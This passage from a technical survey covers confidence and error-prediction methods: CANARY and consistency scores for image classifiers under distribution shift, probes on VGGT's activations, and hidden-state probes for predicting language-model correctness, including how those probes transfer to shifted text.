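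CANARY trains no network, but it isn't strictly a fixed score. Shin and Kim tune one parameter, w, on clean validation images with known labels, choosing the value that gives the highest AUROC for separating the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva's normalised logit score also has one parameter tuned on right and wrong answers. Tuning a single parameter carries little risk of overfitting, but the score can't learn which kinds of image the network gets wrong.

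### CANARY under 77 shifts

The test sets were ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions at five strengths, ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of the classes. That makes 77 shifts for each network. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
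| Maximum softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| SIRC with residual length | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis introduced in 2022, also combines softmax confidence with a second signal. Here the second signal is the length of ViM's residual, which is computed without using the predicted class.

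The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on ViT-B/16, meaning wrong answers tended to lie closer to a class average than right ones. Normalising the features, which had made it the best out-of-distribution score in Müller and Hein's comparison, raised its result only to 0.456. So the benchmarks for unfamiliar images did not predict how badly the score would rank a classifier's own mistakes.

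CANARY improves only slightly on softmax confidence. The gain is 0.0008 on ViT-B/16, or about one more correctly ordered pair of right and wrong answers in every 1,250, and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4, or about one in 114. It is larger on natural shifts than on most corruptions, reaching 0.028 on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4.

There seems to be more room for improvement when softmax confidence is weak. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. The version whose softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on clean images gained 0.0008 on shifted images, and the version with 0.865 gained 0.0042. A developer can therefore estimate from clean validation data whether the method is worth adding.

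The stronger argument for CANARY is that it rarely does worse than softmax confidence. Over five networks and 385 shifts, its AUROC was at least as high in 379 cases, and its largest shortfall was 0.0002. SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence in 215 cases, with a largest shortfall of 0.039, and Trust Score did so in 17, with a largest shortfall of 0.133. CANARY's consistency is partly due to its design, because a weight of 0.95 keeps its ranking close to that of softmax confidence. The weight was also set on the validation images that ImageNet-C corrupts, though this probably matters little with a single parameter.

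fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R on all five networks, with 0.856 against 0.829 on ViT-B/16. But it fell to 0.814 on images with added noise, where softmax confidence had 0.858, so choosing fDBD for ImageNet-R would have required knowing the shift in advance.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY misses errors on shifted images whose features are typical of the wrong class in every direction, including the discarded ones. These images have ordinary residuals and high softmax confidence. For example, CANARY would miss the error on a drawing of a wolf that the network processes exactly like a photograph of a husky. No measure of distance to the training images of the predicted class can detect this kind of error.

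The comparison covered 19 other scores, none of which was a network trained on the classifier's mistakes. It therefore extends the FD-Shifts result for fixed formulas to newer classifiers but does not address the question about learned estimators.

### Answers that survive small changes

Another possible source of extra information is to alter the image slightly and see whether the answer changes. In their October 2026 study, Kalita and Singh used six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

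consistency = ½·S + ½·(1 − D)

where S is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and D is the average change in the top softmax probability. If five of the six changes keep the class and the probability moves by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.87.

On clean images, the consistency score ranked answers less well than the maximum softmax probability did in every family of models. The largest test used four convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet weights and a newly trained output layer, on four datasets. AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for softmax confidence, a deficit of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency did worse in all sixteen combinations of network and dataset, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained from the start on CIFAR-10, the deficit was 0.016.

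A short argument explains most of this. For the predicted class to change, its logit has to fall and a rival's has to rise by a combined amount at least as large as the margin between them. If the logits move by a vector Δ, two of its entries can contribute at most √2·‖Δ‖ in total, so an answer can change only if

margin ≤ √2·‖Δ‖

An image with a margin of 3 keeps its class if its logits move by a distance of 2, because that movement can change the margin by at most √2 × 2, or about 2.83. Whether the class changes therefore depends on the margin, which can be computed from the original output, and on the size of the movement. As noted earlier, the size of the movement adds almost nothing on clean images once the margin is known.

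Kalita and Singh used the inequality to certify images. They measured √2·‖Δ‖ for the most disruptive of the six changes on 1,000 calibration images, took roughly the 95th percentile, and certified any new image whose margin exceeded it. The calibration images need no labels. If the new images come from the same source, the chance that an image is certified and still changes class is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs. The rule certified 23% of images, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of those and 82.6% of the rest. Because the rule only thresholds the margin, it can't rank answers better than the margin does. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it certified fewer than 1%.

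Averaging predictions over altered images worked better than measuring how much the predictions disagreed. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the mean confidence over mirror images and two-pixel shifts had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original softmax confidence. On a more varied set of 13 models, both had an AUROC of 0.865.

### Gains that didn't transfer

The consistency score helped when something had inflated the network's confidence. Under the weakest of the attacks described earlier, which pushed softmax confidence below chance, it separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, consistency ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.32 for softmax confidence. Among 19 ordinary corruptions, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise and trailed it by about 0.04 on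 blur. Averaged over all 19, it was slightly behind softmax confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835.

Since the best signal depends on the corruption, a trained model might learn when to use each one. Kalita and Singh fitted models on right and wrong answers that used both confidence and consistency as inputs, and compared them with models that used confidence alone. The gain on noisy images depended on what the training data had contained:

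| Training images for the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Every corruption except noise | +0.002 |

The fourth premise fails here in a controlled setting. Noisy images contained the sign of failure, and the model could learn it from labelled examples of noise. When trained on other corruptions, it learned a relation between consistency and error that didn't hold for noise. For blur and for digital corruptions, training in each case on the other kinds of corruption made the combined model worse than confidence alone, by 0.046 and 0.012 respectively.

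Labeled examples of a related shift gave about half the gain of labeled examples of the exact shift. This suggests that a developer who expects noisy cameras could collect mistakes under several kinds of noise without matching the real noise precisely. The experiment offers no help with shifts that nobody anticipated.

### A learned estimator on a current vision model

In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (October 2026) found a large advantage for a learned estimator. VGGT is a network with about a billion parameters that takes photographs of a scene and predicts, in one pass, where the cameras were and how far away each point is. It gives a confidence for each point but no direct measure of confidence for the camera positions. Srinivasan and Nordström trained a probe on VGGT's activations to predict when those positions are badly wrong.

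Srinivasan and Nordström used HardMatch, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial view and a ground view of the same gate. People had marked matching points in each pair. If VGGT's estimate of the cameras is right, the match for a point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. Srinivasan and Nordström counted a pair as a failure when the median distance between the marked points and these lines was more than 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the 903 pairs.

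The probe is a logistic regression. It takes the activations of one late layer, averages them over each photograph and then over the pair, and compresses the result to 128 numbers. The photographs fall into 97 categories, and every test pair came from a category that was absent from the probe's training data. The researchers repeated the experiment on a second reconstruction model, π³:

| Score (AUROC, per cent) | VGGT | π³ |
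|---|---|---|
| The model's own point confidence | 79.7 | 62.2 |
| Classifier trained on all the model's outputs | 77.7 | 76.9 |
| Similarity of the two photographs' features, best layer | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Linear probe on a late layer | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Own confidence, most confident half of the pairs | 69.9 | 52.8 |
| Linear probe, most confident half of the pairs | 90.0 | 92.7 |

The probe also detected many of VGGT's confident errors. VGGT failed on 12.2% of the half of the pairs where its confidence was highest. Within that half, its confidence ranked failures poorly and the probe ranked them well, with a lead of 20 points, compared with 14 points on all pairs. Keeping only the half of the pairs rated most reliable would give a failure rate of 12.4% using VGGT's confidence and 3.8% using the probe. One pair that the probe missed had an extreme difference in zoom, high confidence and a median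 error of 115 pixels.

The outputs contained little of this information, since for VGGT a classifier trained on all of them did no better than the point confidence. The information appeared in the activations partway through the network. Probes on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded 65.2% accuracy. In the layers that combine the two photographs, accuracy stayed near that level through the tenth block and reached 93% after the fifteenth. A fixed score, the similarity between the two photographs' features in VGGT's last block, also captured part of the information and beat the model's own confidence without any training. The same formula worked less well for π³, reaching at most 68.7%, while the trained probe did almost equally well on both models.

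Two features of this task help to explain why the probe succeeded where ConfidNet had gained so little. An image classifier's softmax output is trained to predict the same thing the confidence score has to judge, whereas VGGT's point confidence describes the depth of individual points, not the position of the cameras, so a learned estimator had more to add. The probe also had about 315 failures to learn from, far more than Gogulapati's regression had.

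Testing on unseen categories is a milder shift than a new hospital or a new kind of noise, because all the pairs come from one benchmark with one definition of failure. Srinivasan and Nordström therefore also applied the HardMatch probe, without retraining, to landmark photographs from PhotoTourism and indoor scenes from ScanNet-1500. The probe still predicted large errors in camera rotation, and on PhotoTourism its predictions reflected more than how much of the scene the two photographs shared. But only about 21 of the 1,262 PhotoTourism pairs had a rotation error above 15 degrees, so moving a single failure from one end of the ranking to the other would change AUROC by almost five points.

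## Probes trained on language-model activations

VGGT's own confidence measured something different from what the probe had to judge. Similarly, a language model's token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not whether it is correct. The model's hidden states may therefore also contain information about errors that its output lacks, and researchers have built many probes to extract it.

### Building a probe

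The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and run the language model on them.
2. Compare each answer with the reference, and label it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Record the hidden states that the model computes for the question and the answer.
4. Choose a layer and one or more tokens, so that a single vector h represents each answer.
5. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from h on some of the questions, and test it on the others.

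The language model's own weights stay fixed. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, writes as

P(right | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Suppose h has two entries, w = (2, 1) and b = −1. An answer with h = (1.2, −0.5) gets a score of σ(0.9) ≈ 0.71, and one with h = (0.2, 0.3) gets σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43. Adding b and applying σ never change the order of two answers, so the ranking depends only on w·h, which measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction of w.

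A probe's calibration depends on which layer it reads. Kale trained a separate probe at every eighth layer of five open models, using the final token's activations and 1,800 examples for each of three domains (factual recall, logic and mathematics). Probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often worse in the last layers. The best probes had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the confidence the models stated when asked about their finished answers. That baseline is weak, however, and the confidence the open models stated before answering had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61.

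Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probes had to pick the best of several finished answers, which a random choice would do 28% of the time. At layer 8, a probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. The 40% is weaker than it looks, because the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels also beat chance, by an amount Kirin could not explain. On that first pass, the real layer 8 probe beat its shuffled control by only 0.06.

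Studies differ in which tokens their probes read. Stacey and colleagues average activations over the whole answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) read the final answer token at the middle layer. They train both a linear probe and a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Kale also tried non-linear probes and found that linear ones most consistently performed best.

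Long vectors create a risk of overfitting, because a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples can usually label every training example correctly, even when the labels are random. To predict correctness, Kirin joins the activations of three layers from each of four passes, which gives 24,576 numbers per answer. It compresses these to the directions in which they vary most before fitting the regression, and penalises large weights.

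The same compression can hide other signals. Kirin at first compressed the hidden states together with a few simple measurements, such as token probability. The simple measurements accounted for only 0.011% of the weight after compression, so the combined probe performed like one that used hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other inputs afterwards solved the problem.

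Flawed labels and data splits can also distort a probe's results. If a model answers each question several times and the researcher splits the answers at random, answers to the same question end up in both the training and the test set. Kirin found that this leak had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Separately, a limit of 224 tokens had cut off many answers to a set of mathematics problems, and only 60.6% counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's program could read were right. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run would partly learn which answers run long.

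### What the main designs read

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 papers on uncertainty in language models, 146 of them aimed at predicting correctness. The probes in these papers differ in their inputs and in what they are trained to predict.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an early probe to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled several answers to each question, counted the question as known if the samples were right, and trained an extra output of the model to predict this. Because each label applies to a whole question, P(IK) cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

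SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is closer to the recipe above. It feeds hidden states to a small neural network and compares layers to find the best one. That comparison needs data separate from the final test set, or the reported result will overstate the network's performance.

Other probes use attention weights. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, which sum to one and determine how much each contributes. Lookback Lens (Chuang and colleagues, 2024) was designed for text based on a source document, such as a summary. It trains a probe on the ratio of each head's weight on the document to its weight on the text generated so far. If a head puts 0.6 on the document and 0.2 on the summary, the ratio is 3. If the weights are reversed, the ratio is one third, which may be a sign that the new words lack support in the document. Because the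 probe is trained to detect support from the source, it would be right to accept a summary that repeats the document's mistakes. Uncertainty heads (Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) are small transformers trained to predict correctness from attention features and the largest logits.

SATMD (Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2025) is a density-based method that computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token at selected layers, as the image methods do for features, and fits a model that predicts correctness from the distances. A model is easier to fit to a few distances per answer than to thousands of activations. However, a distance doesn't record the direction in which a hidden state differs from the stored examples, and that direction may be what separates errors from correct answers.

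### Learning to imitate a costly score

Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict a fixed score, semantic entropy, which is the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the score in 2023. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. A group's probability is the total probability of its answers or the share of samples in it. Suppose a model gives "10 cents" three times, "$0.10" three times and "5 cents" four times. Treating the three wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.67, whichever amount is correct.

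The score takes a lot of computation. Besides generating the answers, twenty samples make 190 pairs to compare, and each pair may need a check in both directions. McCabe and colleagues (2026) showed that the score also tends to be too low, because a small sample misses some of the meanings a model could produce. Ten samples can show at most ten meanings, so the estimate cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

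Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. Training requires sampling several answers to each question, but it doesn't require reference answers. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden states from a single pass. However, it learns the weaknesses of semantic entropy, including high confidence in a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

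*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe trained to imitate it, on patient summaries in which medical experts had marked unsupported passages. Because the model had not written the summaries, the researchers had to adapt both methods by prompting it to explain each sentence ten times. Across two models and two sets of summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.64 for separating unsupported from supported words. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.72 and was higher than semantic entropy's in three of the four cases. Because of the adaptations, these results are weak evidence about either original method.

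Xiao and colleagues run the model on the summary twice, with and without the patient's hospital record, and train decision trees on 454 features of its outputs and activations. The trees' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94. The most consistent predictors were how much the record changed the logits and the probabilities of neighbouring words. Each dataset contained only 100 summaries, so the result needs testing on more.

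Imitation can also make it possible to estimate confidence without generating the answer. Kale first trains a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trains a predictor on hidden states from before it to reproduce that probe's output. If tᵢ is the first probe's confidence for example i and ĉᵢ the predictor's, training minimises Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)². As in ConfidNet, the target is a graded value instead of a right-or-wrong label. Kale reports that the predictor recovered much of the calibration gained by using hidden states from after the answer.

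### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 40% accuracy. A probe that recognises only which questions are hard has an AUROC of 0.77, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. Its scores are enough to decide which questions to pass to a person, but they can't help choose among several answers to the same question. The probe may also fail on new data where different features indicate that a question is hard.

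Kirin tested for this confound using logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. An earlier test had read the hidden states just before the line headed "final answer". But in 56% of the answers, the correct conclusion had already appeared in the reasoning by then, so the probe might have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and excluded answers in which a conclusion had already appeared by that point.

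On the first 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. Proof depth, the number of rules that a question requires, and the length of the question reached 0.686 without any activations at all. A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested the role of difficulty more directly:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
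| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The facts about the question included its length, proof depth and numbers of facts and rules. With them, the baseline matched the hidden states, which added only 0.053 to it (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline had an unfair advantage because it also included which option was correct. Kirin added this because the hidden states turned out to contain it, but it wouldn't be available for a new question. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the probe's signal reflects the question's difficulty, and Kirin makes no claim about that.

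Comparing two answers to the same question removes difficulty as a factor. The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the token probabilities and question facts. So the hidden states contained information about the particular answer.

That signal seems linked to timing. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these early-conclusion pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest, which is about chance. The probe may mostly have detected reasoning that was about to reach a conclusion too soon.

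The text also contained the signal. A simple word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. A fine-tuned language model given those tokens did about as well as the probe on most comparisons, but its AUROC on the first set fell from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin changed how the answers were labelled. A probe that only matches a text classifier adds little information beyond the text, though it takes little compute.

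The result may not extend beyond these puzzles and this version of the model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on a sister model, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. The early signal also gave no measurable improvement in deciding which questions to reject when added to a baseline that used the agreement among several finished answers.

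### Which errors a probe misses

A reasoning model may give a wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem, because it was unlucky on one attempt, or because a single mistake ruined a promising attempt. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) asked whether probes detect these failures equally well. They ran versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems and sampled at least four attempts at each.

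To classify a wrong attempt, they stopped it at various points and sampled 8 or 16 continuations from each. They counted an attempt as lost from the first point where neither that point nor any later one led to the right answer in more than 10% of continuations. This gives three types of failure:

- A capability gap is lost from the start.
- A single-step failure becomes lost partway through.
- A near miss is never lost, although the attempt itself ended wrongly.

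The confidence probe was a small transformer that took as input the hidden states of two middle layers, step by step, and was trained on whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 on both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe's lead was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for crediting the hidden states with the improvement.

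The probe was also well calibrated overall, but that average hid large differences between failures. The table shows the share of each type that it missed, meaning that it gave the wrong answer a confidence of at least 0.5 at the last step:

| Type of failure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Single-step failure | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

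The probe was most often wrongly confident about the attempts least likely to succeed. An estimator that gave the true chance of success would show the opposite pattern. By the last step of a capability gap or a single-step failure, at most about one continuation in ten still succeeds, so the estimator's confidence should be far below 0.5. Near misses keep a better chance and should get higher scores. Grading mistakes explain little of the probe's misplaced confidence, since correcting them only lowered the 79.7% figure to 77.9%.

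The length of the attempt, the position of the answer, the difficulty of the problem and the chance of success at the start explained some of the difference between single-step failures and near misses. After adjusting for these four factors, single-step failures were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed on the larger model, but only 3.7 points more likely on the smaller one.

A second probe on the same layers reversed the order. For wrong attempts, Subhnil and colleagues trained it on the share of continuations that succeeded, instead of on the final result. On the larger model, the first probe scored a random single-step failure above a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The labels are the most likely cause, because training on them directly favors the correct order, but differences in architecture and training schedule may also have contributed.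 Repeated attempts are therefore better training data for a developer who wants to know whether to try again or hand a problem to a stronger model, though they take more work to collect than single right-or-wrong labels.

Finding the fatal step was even harder. A probe trained on the smaller model to find this step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt came that close in 46.9%, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. However, labels based on so few continuations are noisy, and averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings.

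### Four places to look

Semantic entropy, token probabilities, hidden states and attention weights come from successive stages of the same computation. Liang and colleagues use this to order them by the information they carry. At each layer, a transformer's attention heads and a small feed-forward network each add an update to the running hidden state. The model then turns the hidden state into token probabilities, and the possible answers can be grouped by meaning. This gives four points of observation:

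component updates → hidden states → token probabilities → meanings

The updates to the hidden state determine its final value, which determines the output probabilities, which can then be grouped by meaning. Each step loses information. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same hidden state as (2, 2) and (−1, −1). The model normalises the final hidden state before computing probabilities, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same probabilities. Grouping by meaning removes the difference between "10 cents" and "$0.10". Any score that uses a later stage could therefore be computed from an earlier one, but generally not the other way round.

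Hidden states are not always a better input for a confidence estimator than the meanings of sampled answers, even though they come earlier in the computation. If the quantity being predicted depends only on meaning, the meanings are enough, and an estimator that reads hidden states has to learn to ignore everything else. Using meanings usually requires many sampled answers but no labels, while using hidden states requires one pass but usually a trained probe.

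To measure the order, Liang and colleagues trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They built the inputs up in stages. The first probe used the meanings of the model's answer and 20 samples, and each later one added features from the next point inwards. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Information used | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
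| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

On one model, hidden states added as much as 0.036 and component updates added almost nothing. On the other two, hidden states never added more than 0.008. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, all the gains were small because the answers are single letters with no wording to vary. Adding inputs sometimes lowered the result, as component updates did on PopQA. More information can't make the best possible ranking worse, so the drop reflects the difficulty of training on more inputs.

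Every row includes the 20 samples, so these figures don't show how well hidden states do without them. They do suggest that much of what a probe finds in the hidden states also reaches the output. Liang and colleagues also split the final hidden state into directions that strongly affect the token probabilities and directions that barely do. The weak directions predicted correctness well on their own, but added almost nothing to the strong ones. The distances that Shin and Kim examined in images were likewise informative but redundant.

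Hidden states helped most with confident errors, where fixed scores are weakest. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so their semantic entropy (uncertainty about meaning) was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A filter based on semantic entropy would accept that answer, but a suitable probe could reject it. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same position, so only comparing their meanings revealed that the model's answer was stable.

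## Probes and token probabilities compared on shifted text

Most of the probe results so far come from questions similar to those the probe was trained on. A developer who trains a probe on trivia questions may later use it on medical ones. There, it might no longer rank errors better than sequence probability, which needs no training. Jaeger and colleagues tested this kind of change on images with the FD-Shifts benchmark, and Stacey and colleagues tested it on text with the ProbeDrift benchmark, for which they trained over 2,000 probes.

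Earlier papers disagreed about how well probes transfer, partly because their tests differed. In a survey by Stacey and colleagues, no two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. About half tested only one kind of shift, and about half left out a strong baseline that needs no training.

### Short answers

ProbeDrift's five settings, introduced earlier, differ in the source of the 1,800 training examples. When the test set is TriviaQA, they come from one of these sources:

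- TriviaQA itself;
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each, covering both question answering and summarisation;
- MedQuAD, a set of medical questions;
- three sets of summaries;
- SamSum, a single set of summarised chats.

The table shows PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets with answers of about two words. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

| Score | Same dataset | Nine mixed datasets | One dataset, same task | Three datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
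|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA, the small network that reads hidden states, beat sequence probability by 0.06 when it was trained on data from the test dataset, but trailed by at least 0.11 in every other setting. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B, it trailed even when the datasets matched, scoring 0.58 against 0.64, and its score fell to between 0.11 and 0.35 on shifted data.

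The decline doesn't follow the order of the settings. Training on medical questions gave a worse probe than training on summaries, although the test was also question answering. Most of the gap came from CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, where the probe's PRR was 0.03 after training on medical questions and 0.33 after training on three sets of summaries. On TriviaQA, training on medical questions gave the better result, 0.46 against 0.36. How similar the training and test tasks are is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

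Only HUQ-SATMD, which combines SATMD's distance-based estimate with sequence probability, beat sequence probability after a shift. It led by 0.02 in one setting on one model, and trailed by 0.05 in the same setting on Gemma. Differences this small could be due to chance. When Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA five times on a smaller version of the benchmark, its PRR with nine mixed training sets had a standard deviation of 0.03. The five runs averaged 0.31 in that setting and 0.22 after a change of task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 for the single run behind the main results. The table's figures for SAPLMA may therefore be slightly too high.

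### Long answers

On three datasets with answers of about 37 words, sequence probability was no better than chance, with a PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. SAPLMA reached 0.32 on Llama when trained on the same dataset it was tested on, but only 0.03 to 0.12 otherwise. Eight other fixed scores, including perplexity and semantic entropy, did little better than sequence probability, and none averaged more than 0.10.

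More training data of a suitable kind didn't solve the problem. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues released probes trained on 10,000 examples, many of them long answers, with a label for each name or other entity in the text. Obeso and colleagues also slightly modified the language model. In ProbeDrift, the probes' PRR was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones.

Some of this failure may be due to the grading. Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on Llama's answers to PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, using two kinds of correctness label. One was AlignScore, the trained grader behind most of their results, and the other was a grade from the language model GPT-5. They then tested both versions with both graders:

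| Label used in training | Grader used in testing | Same dataset | Nine mixed datasets | Three datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 supplied both the training labels and the test grades, the probe kept a useful part of its ranking ability on shifted text. The same probe did worse than random on the dataset it was trained on when AlignScore supplied the test grades. The two graders evidently score long answers on different qualities. AlignScore gives low scores to bare yes-or-no answers, so a probe trained on its scores may learn to recognise those answers. GPT-5's grades agreed more closely with a human's on news summaries (0.52 against 0.32, where 1 is complete agreement), but neither figure is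 good. The claim that probes fail on long answers is therefore less certain than the claim about short ones.

### Choices that matter only after a shift

The choice of layer is one of several design choices that barely affect a probe on familiar data but affect it greatly on new data. Stacey and colleagues compared layers on six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When SAPLMA was trained and tested on the same dataset, its average PRR was 0.59 at the middle layer and 0.55 at the last layer. When it was trained on a different task, its average PRR fell to 0.20 at the middle layer and 0.05 at the last. A developer who tested only on familiar data would see a gap of 0.04 and might reasonably ignore it. The one exception was the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on which later layers did better.

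A probe's performance also depends on which tokens it reads. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer gave 0.59 on familiar data, and using only the last token gave 0.57. With nine mixed training sets, both methods scored 0.27, but after a change of task, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. The last token's hidden state may contain more information about how answers in a particular dataset end, which averaging would dilute. Under shift, a token picked at random from the answer did about as well as the last one.

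Training on four times as many examples of the same kind raised SAPLMA's PRR on Llama only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62 on familiar data, from 0.36 to 0.40 with mixed training sets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 after a change of task.

### Correctness stays readable

A probe might fail on new data because the hidden states there contain no information about correctness, or because they encode it differently. To find out which, Stacey and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds the few directions in the hidden states that best predict a target. They fitted two directions to predict AlignScore and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

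| Training data | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Nine mixed datasets | 0.26 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Three datasets, other task | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.09 |

The first row shows that PubMedQA's hidden states contain information about the grades. The hidden states from the nine mixed datasets do too, since the directions fitted to them reached a correlation of 0.62 on their own training examples. But those directions were useless on PubMedQA, so the fourth premise, that the sign of an error means the same thing on new data, failed here.

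The figure of 0.62 probably overstates how much can be learned about individual answers from the mixed data. It comes from the examples used for fitting, and a direction could also predict the grades just by recognising text from whichever of the nine datasets the model does badly on, as a probe could by recognising hard questions.

### Nineteen inputs to the same probe

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, studied which activations a probe should use. They tested 19 inputs to the same linear probe on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. Three of the datasets have short-answer questions, two have yes-or-no questions, and two have multiple-choice questions.

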